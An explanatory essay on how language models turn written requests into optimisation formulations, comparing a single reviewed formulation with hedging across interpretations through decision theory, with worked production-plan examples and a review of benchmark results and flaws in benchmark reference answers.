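# Hedging over several interpretations versus extracting and reviewing a single goal

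## From a written request to an optimised plan

Mathematical optimisation finds the best plan within a set of limits. Factories use it to decide what to make, hospitals to roster nurses and delivery firms to route vans. Operations research, the field that applies it to practical decisions, has always started with a slow step in which someone who knows the business describes the problem in words and a specialist turns the words into mathematics. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models for the specialist's part. The resulting formal problem sometimes differs from the one the user had in mind. The two broad ways to deal with this are to work harder on getting a single formal problem right, or to keep several readings of the request and pick a plan that does acceptably under all of them.

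Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, divide the work into formulating the problem, choosing an algorithm to solve it and validating the result. *OPT-Engine* (2026) divides the steps before solving more finely, into a request in ordinary language, a mathematical model and the code that passes the model to a solver. A solver is a program, such as Gurobi or CPLEX, that searches for the best plan. Below, *formulation* means the formal problem the solver receives, and *goal extraction* means the step in which a language model produces that problem from the request.

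### A small production plan

*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) gives a request small enough to solve by hand. A plant makes gearbox housings and mounting brackets during an eight-hour shift. Each item needs one hour at the inspection benches. A housing takes two hours in the machine cell and a bracket takes one, and the cell has ten machine-hours a day. Each housing earns $120 and each bracket $90. How many of each should the plant make?

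A formulation has three parts:

- Decision variables: x, the number of housings, and y, the number of brackets.
- Objective: maximise 120x + 90y.
- Constraints: x + y ≤ 8 (inspection), 2x + y ≤ 10 (machining), and neither x nor y below zero.

Because the objective and constraints are linear, the feasible plans form a polygon, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The corners here are no output ($0), five housings ($600), eight brackets ($720), and two housings with six brackets ($780). The solver returns the last plan because it earns the most.

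A formulation is *faithful* if it encodes the problem the user meant, and formulations that look quite different can all be faithful. Zadorojniy and colleagues point out that multiplying both profits by ten, as a change of currency might, changes the reported total but not the best plan. Comparing totals with a reference answer, a common way of grading these systems, would wrongly fail that formulation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *OptArgus* that an unfaithful formulation can also pass, because it can match the reference total while lacking a constraint that happens not to matter for that day's numbers.

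### What the optimiser does with a mistake

Now suppose the plant stays the same and the formulation changes.

| What the solver receives | Plan it returns | Profit it reports (dollars) | What happens in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful formulation | 2 housings, 6 brackets | 780 | The plant earns 780 |
| Profits of 140 and 60 | 5 housings, no brackets | 700 | The plant earns 600 |
| No inspection limit | No housings, 10 brackets | 900 | The benches have time for only 8 items |

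As the error in an input grows, the solver's plan stays at one corner and then jumps to another. With the housing profit correct at 120 dollars, the figure for brackets could fall from 90 to 61 dollars without changing the plan. At 59 dollars, the plan becomes five housings and no brackets, and the plant earns 180 dollars, or 23 per cent, less than it could have.

Some wrong numbers do no harm, while others lead to a worse plan, and the size of the error is a poor guide to which. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from candy blending, where the best achievable profit is 2,800 dollars. A planner with an outdated price for glucose syrup would expect 3,250 dollars but still choose the right blend. An outdated maltose price changes the blend. If the planner knows everything except which maltose price is correct, no blend is guaranteed to come within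 9 per cent of the best profit at the true price. The shortfall from the best plan for the true goal is called *regret*.

The missing constraint in the last row of the table is a worse error because it makes the broken formulation look better than the faithful one. Removing a constraint can only add plans to the set the solver searches, so the reported profit can rise but never fall.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, but the objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final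 state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute and score better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be harmful. Losses grow without limit only under further conditions, including that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. A factory's plan usually runs into other limits first, so for ordinary planning the theorem shows that optimisation pushes omitted attributes down but gives little indication of how much harm this does.

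None of this produces an error message. *SemOPT* (2026) separates syntactic errors, where the code crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, from semantic errors, where the code runs and returns a value but misrepresents the request. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), existing systems typically start debugging only when the code fails to execute, so they don't correct semantic errors. A survey, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), calls these cases "silent formulation failures". In the plant, the solver would label the ten-bracket plan "optimal", which is correct for the problem it received.

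### Translation errors and ambiguity

A *translation error* is a mistake in the formulation that the request contained enough information to avoid. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a timber-trading problem. The request gives a storage capacity of 200,000, but the faulty code divides that figure by 10,000, which caps the inventory at 20. It also charges the storage cost several times for the same stock. The code runs without reporting an error, but a careful reader could find both faults by checking it against the request. The same is true of the mistakes that Li and colleagues catalogue, such as a reversed sign, "exactly two" turned into "at most two", or a whole-number count turned into a fraction.

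*Ambiguity* is a different problem, in which the text does not settle which of several formulations the user means. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production plan with a demand of 1,000 units. The request could mean that the factory must meet this demand exactly, or that it may deliver some units late. The same problem would arise at the plant if the manager added "we have an order for four housings" to the request. If the order has to leave today, the formulation needs the constraint x ≥ 4, and the best plan is four housings and two brackets for 660 dollars. If it can wait, the old plan is still the best, at 780 dollars. Each of these is an *interpretation*, a reading precise enough to write down as a formulation, and rereading the request will not show which one the manager meant.

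Ge and colleagues turn this into a formal test. For a request P, B(P) is the set of all plausible ways to fill in what P leaves open, and each completion c in B(P) leads to a formulation structure φ(P, c). The request is complete if the set {φ(P, c) : c in B(P)} has exactly one member, and incomplete if it has more. The result depends heavily on which completions count as plausible, since a pedantic enough reader can find a second reading of almost any request. The test also covers only structure, though a missing number can change the plan just as much. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, consider a user who wants the cheapest production plan but leaves out the cost of overtime. The translator can then stop, use a default or guess.

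Some requests look complete but are wrong. In *The First Step of Decision Making*, She, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a planner who reports the regular working capacity but forgets the overtime already on the schedule. The formulation matches the text and the solver solves it correctly, but the company pays outsiders for work it could have done itself. The paper calls such an error recoverable if every specification consistent with the description implies the same correction. For example, a budget given as "approximately 80" is recoverable if another sentence contains the exact total, but otherwise someone has to ask for it.

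*TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) addresses requirements so obvious to the people involved that nobody writes them down. In its toy factory, each machine needs a motor, but the formulation omits that rule. The optimal plan therefore assembles three machines and makes no motors, for an objective value of 15. The best workable plan scores 14. If the request also omits the rule, comparing it with the formulation will not expose the fault. A hedging system will miss the fault too, unless one of its interpretations includes the rule.

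### Four responses

A system that has a request and some doubt about its meaning can do four things.

It can *commit*, optimising one formulation as if it were certainly right. For the plant's order, a language model would pick whichever reading seemed more usual. Ge and colleagues use the term "premature formulation" for systems that declare themselves ready while basic facts are still open. Their example is a courier-routing model that assumes, without checking, that the courier returns to the starting point.

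It can *check* the formulation against the request, by machine or by human review. For instance, the plant can make nothing with zero inspection hours, so a formulation that still yields 900 dollars in that case must be faulty. These checks help catch translation errors, but they can't determine which of the two readings of the order is intended, because both agree with the text.

It can *ask* the user. Tang and colleagues offer a way to calculate what an answer is worth. They score a plan's loss as 1 if nobody can carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the gap between the plan's value and the best achievable value, taken as a share of the latter and never counted as more than 1. The cost of not knowing a fact is then

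Δ = min over plans of max{loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true}.

For the order, the usual plan of two housings has a loss of 1 if the customer needs four today. Making four housings and two brackets has a loss of 0 in that case and 120/780, about 0.15, if the order could have waited. No plan has a smaller worst-case loss, so Δ is about 0.15. If Δ were zero, one plan would be best either way, and asking the manager would waste their time.

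Or it can *hedge*, which means choosing a plan by how it performs across several interpretations. Here the cautious hedge is the plan just described, four housings and two brackets, which also happens to be the best plan for the strict reading. With more interpretations, a hedged plan may not be the best one for any of them.

Checking, asking and training a more accurate translator all count as improving a single formulation, because in each case the final plan comes from one formulation. A method can produce several drafts without hedging. Abdul Rahman and colleagues generate up to ten candidate programs and use the solver to help score each one, but they return only the top scorer's plan. *TriVAL* (2026) lists the ambiguities in a request and then adopts one interpretation of each, guided by context and modelling convention, so it also commits to a single formulation. Bouscary and colleagues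 start with plans that users have already overridden and use the corrections to repair the one formulation in use.

A system could combine these responses by checking its translations, asking the manager about the order, and hedging over whatever the manager could not answer. The practical disagreement is therefore about where to spend effort next.

### The two positions

Few authors debate this question directly. Most papers present a tool and mention the alternative in one sentence or not at all, so both positions are largely reconstructed from what research groups choose to build.

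Mishra (2026), in *YUKTI*, comes closest to making the full case for hedging. Mishra objects that the dominant pipelines commit to a single objective with fixed numbers, even though the language model had to invent some of those numbers. Mishra calls a plan that is best only if every guess is right "silently fragile", and proposes a system that carries a range for each uncertain number through to the choice of plan. Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, likewise call approaches that output one model "risky", since nothing guarantees that any single generated model is reliable. But they stop short of hedging, because a person reviews the portfolio of candidates and commits to one.

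The strongest argument for hedging is that better translation cannot remove every ambiguity, because a sentence with two readings still has two when a more capable model reads it. Asking users may not settle the matter, since they are often busy and sometimes do not know the answer themselves. The optimiser will take whichever reading it receives and push the plan to a corner of the feasible region. On this argument, the remaining doubt should be kept until the plan is chosen, when somebody can work out what hedging against it would cost. In the plant, hedging costs at most 120 dollars and guards against breaking a promise to a customer.

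No comparable manifesto argues for a single formulation, and the closest work is on verification methods. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, call verification "a central adoption bottleneck" and want tests that prove a fault whenever they raise an alarm. Supporters of a single formulation can argue that much of what looks like uncertainty is error, and that a hedge inherits the errors in the formulations it combines. If every candidate omits the limit on inspection hours, a plan that does well under all of them may still need ten hours on benches that have eight. Where the request is ambiguous, one question can permanently settle its meaning, whereas a hedge sacrifices some performance every day. People can also read, dispute and correct a single formulation. Bouscary and colleagues require any repair to have a clear real-world meaning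 so that users can inspect it. When a plan is a compromise among six objectives, it is less clear what a manager should inspect.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to have a person keep revising the objective as the situation changes. This is closer to asking the person than to hedging, so their theorem favours hedging less than it might seem to.

The choice of test problems also affects what a high score shows. *OptiMind* (2025), a project to train small models for formulation, found many benchmark problems with missing data or conflicting aims, including one that asked for minimum cost and maximum coverage at once. The researchers filled the gaps, partly with values made up by OpenAI's models, and corrected the conflicts by hand. This is sensible for a test of translation, but it removes the cases where hedging could have helped. A high score on the cleaned problems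 is therefore evidence about translation errors, but it provides very little evidence about ambiguity.

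## When decision theory favours hedging

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. Economists usually apply it to facts about the world, such as next year's demand or the effect of a medical treatment. The same mathematics works when the unknown fact is what a user meant. Each interpretation replaces a possible state of the world, and every plan has a score under each interpretation.

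Committing to one interpretation resembles "as-if optimization", a common practice in economics that Manski (2019) describes in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. A researcher estimates the numbers in a model and then picks the decision that would be best if the estimates were accurate. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) connects this false certainty with the belief that a scientist should settle on one theory even when several fit the data equally well. The economist Milton Friedman gave that advice in 1953, though he admitted that the choice must be partly arbitrary. Manski knows of no work in the philosophy of science on whether choosing the simplest theory leads to good decisions, and he argues that a policy maker can decide sensibly without accepting any single theory.

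### Three rules for choosing a plan

Suppose a request has two interpretations, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Plan a is best for A and plan b is best for B, but each does badly if the user meant the other interpretation. Plan h is a compromise between the two plans.

For any plan x, let vᵢ(x) be its score if the user meant interpretation i, and let pᵢ be the probability of that interpretation. Manski's 2019 paper sets out three standard rules:

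- Expected value: choose the x that maximises Σ pᵢvᵢ(x), the average score weighted by probability.
- Worst-case choice, or maximin: choose the x that maximises minᵢ vᵢ(x), its lowest score under any interpretation.
- Minimax regret: choose the x that minimises maxᵢ [max over z of vᵢ(z) − vᵢ(x)]. The bracket is the regret of x under interpretation i, and z can be any available plan.

| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
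|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | −100 | 60 | −100 | 200 |
| b | −100 | 100 | −60 | −100 | 200 |
| h | 85 | 70 | 82 | 70 | 30 |

Plan h ranks first under all three rules, but the rules do not always agree. Worst-case choice and minimax regret give the same ranking here because the best achievable score is 100 under both interpretations. If a third interpretation is added under which a scores −110, h scores −120 and b scores −130, worst-case choice switches to a, which has the highest minimum. Yet a is only 10 points better than h under the third interpretation and 170 points worse under B. Minimax regret still selects h, whose largest regret remains 30.

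Under minimax regret, a plan that nobody would choose can affect the choice between the others, which the statistician Herman Chernoff considered a serious fault in 1954. Suppose we return to the two original interpretations and add a plan g that scores 72 under A and 90 under B. Its largest regret is 28, so it beats h. If we then delete b, the best remaining score under B is 90, which lowers h's regret there to 20, and h beats g. Manski replies that this matters only if it makes the user worse off. Minimax regret never requires anyone to choose a plan that another plan matches or beats under every interpretation. Even so, a constraint that removes only unwanted options can change a hedged plan, which a manager might find hard to understand.

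Expected value depends on how the scores are scaled. Boutilier (2003) studied decisions that average over several possible utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of how much a user wants each outcome, and found that these decisions are sensitive to how each function is written. In the example, dividing all the scores under B by ten does not change which plans are better under B, but it raises a's expected value to 78 and lowers h's to 69.4, so hedging no longer looks worthwhile. If A measures dollars and B measures late deliveries, someone has to put a price on a late delivery before averaging. The other two rules also compare scores across interpretations, so using them also requires that price.

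Only expected value needs probabilities, which may be hard to supply. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, thought the worst-case approach reasonable when probabilities do not exist or are unknown. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply minimax regret to software with incomplete information about its user's values. They argue that upper and lower bounds on those values are often much easier to obtain than probabilities. The expected loss also cannot exceed the largest regret, whatever the probabilities are. If A and B are the only possibilities, the average shortfall for h cannot exceed 30 points.

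### What hedging is worth, and what an answer is worth

The gain from hedging over committing is the *value of including uncertainty*. If m is the likeliest interpretation and xₘ is the best plan for it, then

value of including uncertainty = max over x of Σ pᵢvᵢ(x) − Σ pᵢvᵢ(xₘ).

In the example this is 82 − 60 = 22 points.

The gain from allowing for uncertainty can be measured against different baseline plans. Max Henrion developed the idea in a 1982 dissertation, and Morgan and Henrion (2012) place it within decision analysis in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a book chapter first published in 1990. In *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, Henrion compares the full analysis with one that fixes every uncertain quantity at its median. A traveller using medians leaves home 80 minutes before take-off and misses the plane about half the time. Allowing for the spread of possible journey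 times moves the best time to leave to about 110 minutes before take-off. *The value of the stochastic solution* (Birge, 1982) instead measures the gain over a plan that replaces each uncertain number with its average. When a sentence has competing interpretations, the most likely one is a more natural baseline, since a language model that commits to one interpretation has to pick from those available.

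The *expected value of perfect information* is the most a decision maker should pay for an answer that settles the matter:

expected value of perfect information = Σ pᵢ max over x of vᵢ(x) − max over x of Σ pᵢvᵢ(x).

With a perfect answer, the system would use a or b as appropriate and always score 100. Hedging already scores 82, so the answer is worth 18 points. The same answer is worth 40 points to a system that would otherwise commit, because committing scores only 60 on average, 22 points less than hedging.

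Hedging and asking are therefore partly substitutes. If interrupting the manager subtracts 25 points, a system that would otherwise commit to one interpretation should ask, since 75 is better than 60. A system that can hedge should do that instead, since 82 is better than 75. If the interruption subtracts only 10 points, both systems should ask. Tang and colleagues measure the value of an answer in a similar way, but use the worst case instead of the average.

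The case for hedging also depends on how likely A is. Moving from a to h loses 15 points if the user meant A and gains 170 if the user meant B. With p as the probability of A, the move pays as long as

15p < 170(1 − p), or p < 170/185 ≈ 0.92.

At the other end, b becomes the best plan once p falls below about 0.14. Between these limits h is best, so the probabilities only have to be roughly right. If the probability of A could be either 0.7 or 0.9, finding out which would not change the plan, so the information has no value for this decision. If the two estimates were 0.85 and 0.97, finding out could be useful, because they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* makes the same point about risk assessment, where describing the uncertainty about a probability often has zero value of information.

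### Adding a check

Suppose now that the language model has written the formulation for A, and that B is what the user meant if the model made a translation error. Suppose also that a check catches 56 per cent of such errors, never raises a false alarm and always leads to a correct repair. The 56 per cent is an assumption, since a real detection rate has to come from testing the checker.

If the system checks and then commits, it scores 100 in the 80 per cent of cases where the formulation was right. It also scores 100 in the 11.2 per cent where the check finds the error, and −100 in the remaining 8.8 per cent. The average is 82.4. If it hedges whenever the check raises no alarm, the average is

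0.112 × 100 + 0.8 × 85 + 0.088 × 70 ≈ 85.4.

| | Then commit | Then hedge |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 82 |
| Check that catches 56 per cent of errors | 82.4 | 85.4 |
| Perfect answer | 100 | 100 |

Ignoring any penalty for running it, the check helps a system that commits to a single goal almost exactly as much as hedging would. Using both is better than using either alone, but the second adds much less than the first. The check adds 22.4 points for a system that commits and only 3.4 for one that hedges. If running the check carries a 5-point penalty, it is best to hedge without it.

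If the check finds no error, the probability of A rises from 0.8 to about 0.90. This is still below the break-even point of 0.92, so hedging remains worthwhile. If the check detected more than about 65 per cent of errors, passing it would raise the probability above that point and committing would be the better choice, even though the check could still miss about a third of errors.

These figures favour the check because they assume it raises no false alarms. If every alarm made the system replace a with b, each percentage point of false alarms would lower the committing system's score by 1.6 points. A false-alarm rate of only 0.25 per cent would bring that score down to the level of plain hedging, and a rate of 14 per cent would cancel the check's whole benefit. The calculation also assumes that the doubt comes from a translation error. A check against the text cannot resolve an ambiguity,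 so for an ambiguous request the scores return to 60 for committing and 82 for hedging.

### When hedging gains nothing

Hedging has no value if one plan is best under every interpretation. At the gearbox plant, for example, the same plan is best whether the profit on a bracket is 70 or 90 dollars. The value of including uncertainty and the value of perfect information are then both zero. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* gives conditions under which a related result holds for plans made over time, so that a simple method that ignores randomness reaches the same decisions as more complicated ones.

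Hedging also gains nothing if no compromise plan exists, as with an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to close a warehouse. Without h, plan a has the highest expected value, 60, and considering B has not changed the decision. But the doubt still lowers the expected score, so a perfect answer is worth the full 40 points and the check is worth 22.4. Even where a compromise exists, it may be too poor to use. If h scored less than 57.5 under A, its expected value would be lower than a's.

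### When the average is a single formulation

Many formulations have a linear objective, which multiplies each quantity in the plan by a weight and adds up the results. If the interpretations share the same constraints and differ only in these weights, then vᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x, where wᵢ is the list of weights under interpretation i. The expected value becomes

Σ pᵢ(wᵢ·x) = (Σ pᵢwᵢ)·x.

The right-hand side is an ordinary objective with average weights, so maximising expected value over all the interpretations gives the same plan as optimising that one objective. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) apply this to robotics in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Their method infers a probability distribution over what the designer wants and has the robot maximise the expected reward. This is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, and they acknowledge that it "disregards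 reward uncertainty while planning".

In the gearbox plant example, the averaged formulation can produce a real compromise. Suppose one reading of the accounts, with probability 0.6, gives profits of $60 per housing and $90 per bracket, while the other gives $120 and $40. The weighted average profits are $84 per housing and $70 per bracket.

| Plan for one shift | Profit if 60 and 90 are right | Profit if 120 and 40 are right | Profit at the averages, 84 and 70 |
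|---|---|---|---|
| 8 brackets | 720 | 320 | 560 |
| 2 housings, 6 brackets | 660 | 480 | 588 |
| 5 housings | 300 | 600 | 420 |

The middle plan has the highest expected profit, although it is not the best under either reading, and a solver given only the average profits, 84 and 70, will find it. Including uncertainty is worth nothing by Birge's measure, because the benchmark already uses these averages, but it is worth 28 dollars compared with committing to the more likely reading. In such cases, hedging and working on a single formulation can lead to the same system. The manager also has one objective to inspect, although neither of its profit figures appears in the accounts.

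The equivalence holds only for expected value. The best plan by minimax regret averages 2.375 housings and 5.25 brackets a shift, and its regret is at most 105 dollars under either reading. The middle plan in the table has a regret of 120 dollars if the second reading is right.

Averaging can also go badly wrong with constraints. The order for four housings may or may not have to leave today. If the two readings are equally likely, the average requirement is two housings. A plan with two housings meets that requirement but breaks the promise to the customer if the order was urgent. *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (Madansky, 1960) analyses replacing uncertain constraint limits with their averages, and gives conditions under which this loses nothing and bounds on the values otherwise. Averaging is poorly suited to an order that is either urgent or not, because no customer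 wants the average amount.

### Caution, and how questions reduce it

Critics have long objected that worst-case choice is too cautious. The statistician Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that this can happen in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. In their model, a policy maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using data that may not reveal which is better even in a large sample. Worst-case choice then keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

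The same thing can happen with interpretations. In the earlier example, the gloomy interpretation made the worst-case rule favour a. The rule does not use probabilities, so it would favour a whether that interpretation had a probability of one in two or one in a million. A language model asked for every possible reading of a request could easily produce a few far-fetched ones, and any of them might then determine the plan.

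Minimax regret is usually less conservative than worst-case planning. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020) reports that people often expect this, and offers supporting evidence. Minimax regret can still be too cautious. If h is unavailable and the system may choose at random, the minimax-regret choice is to toss a fair coin between a and b, because this halves the largest expected regret from 200 to 100. But a system that knows A is four times as likely as B would do better to choose a, which has an expected score of 60, compared with zero for the coin toss. Montiel Olea and colleagues find similar behaviour in their model. When the data leave enough doubt, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise.

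Researchers in *preference-robust optimisation* respond instead by making the set of possibilities smaller. In *Preference robust optimization for quasi-concave choice functions*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2020) describe an approach in which the system collects partial information about the decision maker's preferences, such as choices between pairs of options. It keeps every description of those preferences that fits the information, then plans for the worst one. Each further answer can rule out some descriptions, so there are fewer to plan for.

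Boutilier and colleagues tested how quickly questions can do this. Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound on the value of each feature, or small combination of features, in a product. It finds the product whose worst-case regret is smallest, along with the rival product and the values that produce that regret. Among the features of those two products, it picks the one whose value is least certain and asks whether that value lies above or below the midpoint of its range. The answer halves the range, and the process repeats.

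In a car-rental problem with 150 unknown values, the largest regret fell from about 18 per cent of the best achievable value to below 2 per cent after 80 questions. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions. A simpler method, which always asks about the widest range, guarantees a steady reduction in regret but performed poorly because it asked about products that did not exist.

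These results weaken the charge of excessive caution, but the users were simulated and always answered correctly. The number of questions is a bigger problem. Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 reasonable for a high-stakes decision but concede that it may be a lot for an ordinary purchase. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) say in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* that surveys of this type usually ask about ten questions to avoid tiring people. Their method asks for a moderate number of comparisons, chosen for how the answers will affect the final recommendation, and allows for inconsistent answers. They applied it to housing policy for homeless people in Los Angeles, where officials could choose between two policies but found it very hard to state their preferences in full. In simulations, the best questions depended on whether the recommendation would use worst-case value or worst-case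 regret, so it makes sense to choose the decision rule before writing the questions.

A request with two readings needs far fewer answers than a product with 150 unknown values. In the running example, asking the user to choose between plans a and b would resolve the ambiguity if the user meant either A or B.

### An interpretation nobody listed

Now suppose that the user may have meant a third interpretation, C, which is not in the candidate set. Its true probability is 0.1, and both a and h score −100 under it. A and B share the other 0.9 in the same proportion as before, so their probabilities are 0.72 and 0.18. The true averages are

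- committing to a: 0.72 × 100 − 0.18 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 44
- hedging with h: 0.72 × 85 + 0.18 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 63.8.

Hedging is still better than committing, by 19.8 points. But C is not in the system's candidate set, so the system would still calculate 60 and 82. Its guarantee that h never scores below 70 is also false. Manski (2019) warns against judging a decision this way. A decision should be tested against every state of the world that the planner believes possible, and a model may include only some of them. A candidate set may likewise include only some of the interpretations the planner believes possible, and here the planner may also have missed some.

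Under C, h scores −100 however A and B are weighted. Better extraction might add C to the candidate set, a reviewer might notice that it is missing, or the user might mention it when asked. How often real candidate sets miss what the user meant is an empirical question.

Missing interpretation C also distorts the system's decision about whether to ask the user. Suppose some plan would score 100 under C. A complete answer from the user would then raise the average score by 36.2 points, from 63.8 to 100. The system would estimate the gain at 18 points and might decide that the question was not worth the user's time. If the question offers only A and B, the user may pick the closer one and never mention C.

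## How often language models formulate the wrong problem

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic recent test. It tested eleven language models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries, running each model five times on each task. The models worked as agents that could read the client's files, write and run code, and question a simulated client. A hidden program then checked every finished plan against the hard constraints of the original job. Grok 4.6 produced a feasible plan in 88 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 85 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 77 per cent and Tencent's Hy3 in 45 per cent.

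The feasible plans averaged between 97 and 101 per cent of the human consultants' score, depending on the model, although each average covers only the tasks for which that model produced a feasible plan. The models fell behind the consultants mainly because they broke rules.

A correct formulation can still lead to an infeasible plan if the code has a bug. But when annotators traced the errors to their origin, coding and delivery accounted for less than half of them for every model. A wrong formulation can also produce a plan that breaks no rule. For six bike-sharing tasks where checking the plan alone was not enough, experts also read the code.

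Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures for slightly older models in *ORAgentBench*. They tested fourteen combinations of model and agent software on 107 tasks, with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best combination passed 36 per cent of all tasks and 21 per cent of the hard ones. A pass required a feasible plan that came very close to a verified reference plan, so a model could formulate the problem faithfully and still fail because it used a weak method to solve it. The gap between 36 and 88 per cent is a poor measure of progress because the tasks and pass marks were different.

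### Textbook problems and industrial ones

Most benchmarks give the model a self-contained description with all the numbers in it, then compare the solver's total with a reference answer. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of the open-weight model Qwen on nine such benchmarks, with 2,634 problems in all. When it had to write a working program in a single attempt, Qwen3.5-9B got 72 per cent right on NL4Opt, a set of linear word problems. It got 28 per cent right on IndustryOR, which draws on cases from industry, and 11 per cent on OptMATH, a harder set.

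Some of those failures come from errors in the code. Qwen3-14B scored 18 per cent on a single attempt and 67 per cent when it could run and revise its program. Single-attempt scores therefore overstate how often a modern system would give its user a wrong formulation. Revision helps less with mistakes that produce no error message. In *SemOPT*, three rounds of self-review repaired 67 per cent of the syntactic errors but only 21 per cent of the semantic ones. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, no version of Qwen averaged more than 73 per cent even with revision.

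Larger commercial models do better on the easier sets but still fail on most of the harder problems. In *OptiAgent* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 80 per cent on NLP4LP, a collection from textbooks and lecture notes, and 83 per cent on ComplexOR. In *OptiVerse* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,000 problems in three tiers of difficulty, including areas that most benchmarks leave out, such as optimal control and games. On the hard tier, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored no more than about 27 per cent.

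Industrial problems are also larger than word problems. *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark* introduces MIPLIB-NL, which adds written descriptions to industrial problems that researchers have long used to test solvers. AI systems that look strong on simpler tests perform much worse on it. Size may not be the only reason, because the industrial problems also have more complicated structures.

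Two projects varied problem size more directly, with different results. *OPT-Engine* generates problems of ten standard types, such as transport and inventory planning, and enlarges them step by step. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost little or no accuracy as long as a solver did the calculation. In *OR-LLM-Bench*, Gao, Ge and colleagues found that accuracy fell abruptly once a description exceeded a certain length, even one well within the model's input limit. On one task, the performance of GPT-5 nano, a small model, dropped by more than 50 per cent, with a practical limit of only about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Model size may explain part of the difference between the two projects. Gao and colleagues also point to the density of the data, because even strong models that correctly identified a problem's structure had trouble matching large blocks of numbers to the right variables.

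### How a wrong formulation gets full marks

Scoring by optimal value is cheap and needs no human judge. If ẑ is the total that the solver reports and z* is the reference answer, *OptiMind* counts a formulation as correct when

|ẑ − z*| / (|z*| + 1) < 10⁻⁶.

*OPT-Engine* is more lenient, accepting a relative error of up to about 0.1%. Neither rule checks the formulation itself.

Suppose the gearbox plant can store at most seven brackets. The best plan makes six, so a formulation that omits the storage limit still gives 780 dollars and passes. If the profit on a bracket later rises from 90 to 130 dollars, the same formulation produces a plan for eight brackets, one more than the plant can store.

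*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) describes a language model that formulated an aircraft-assignment problem from ComplexOR incorrectly but still matched the reference total exactly. The model wrote two of the four correct constraints, left out the capacity limit and the restriction of certain variables to zero or one, and added a constraint that did not belong.

In *OptiMind*, experts read 30 randomly chosen answers with matching totals and found that all 30 formulations were correct. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out that nearly 10 per cent of answers with matching totals have wrong formulations. All 30 also came from the project's own model, so other models could have a different rate.

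Value matching can also be too strict, because rescaling the profits changes the total but not the plan. A benchmark's error rate measures how often the total is wrong, which could be higher or lower than the share of requests that end in a worse plan.

### Mistakes in the reference answers

The reference answers themselves are often wrong. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports a "surprisingly high error rate" in the standard datasets and provides cleaned data and a new leaderboard.

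The *OptiMind* team of operations research faculty and doctoral students reviewed three test sets four times over a month. They judged that 50 per cent of the problems in IndustryOR, 51 per cent in Mamo-Complex and 41 per cent in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some problems lacked data or had the wrong answer. Others had no feasible solution, or left it unclear whether a quantity had to be a whole number. The same model, using the same method, scored between 40 and 60 per cent before the test sets were cleaned and between 70 and 90 per cent afterwards.

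On those figures, at least half of the apparent failures disappeared without any improvement in the model. Wrong answers explain only part of this. Filling the gaps in a problem also makes it easier to formulate, and real users do not have a panel of experts to do that for their requests.

Other groups, including the SIRL and LogiOR projects, have independently cleaned the same benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems in each version that two OpenAI models got right on the first attempt.

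| Who cleaned the benchmark | IndustryOR, o4-mini | IndustryOR, GPT-5 | Mamo-Complex, o4-mini | Mamo-Complex, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OptiMind* | 72 | 83 | 76 | 88 |
| SIRL | 61 | 70 | 58 | 73 |
| LogiOR | 66 | 68 | no result | no result |
| *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* | 68 | 67 | 59 | 66 |

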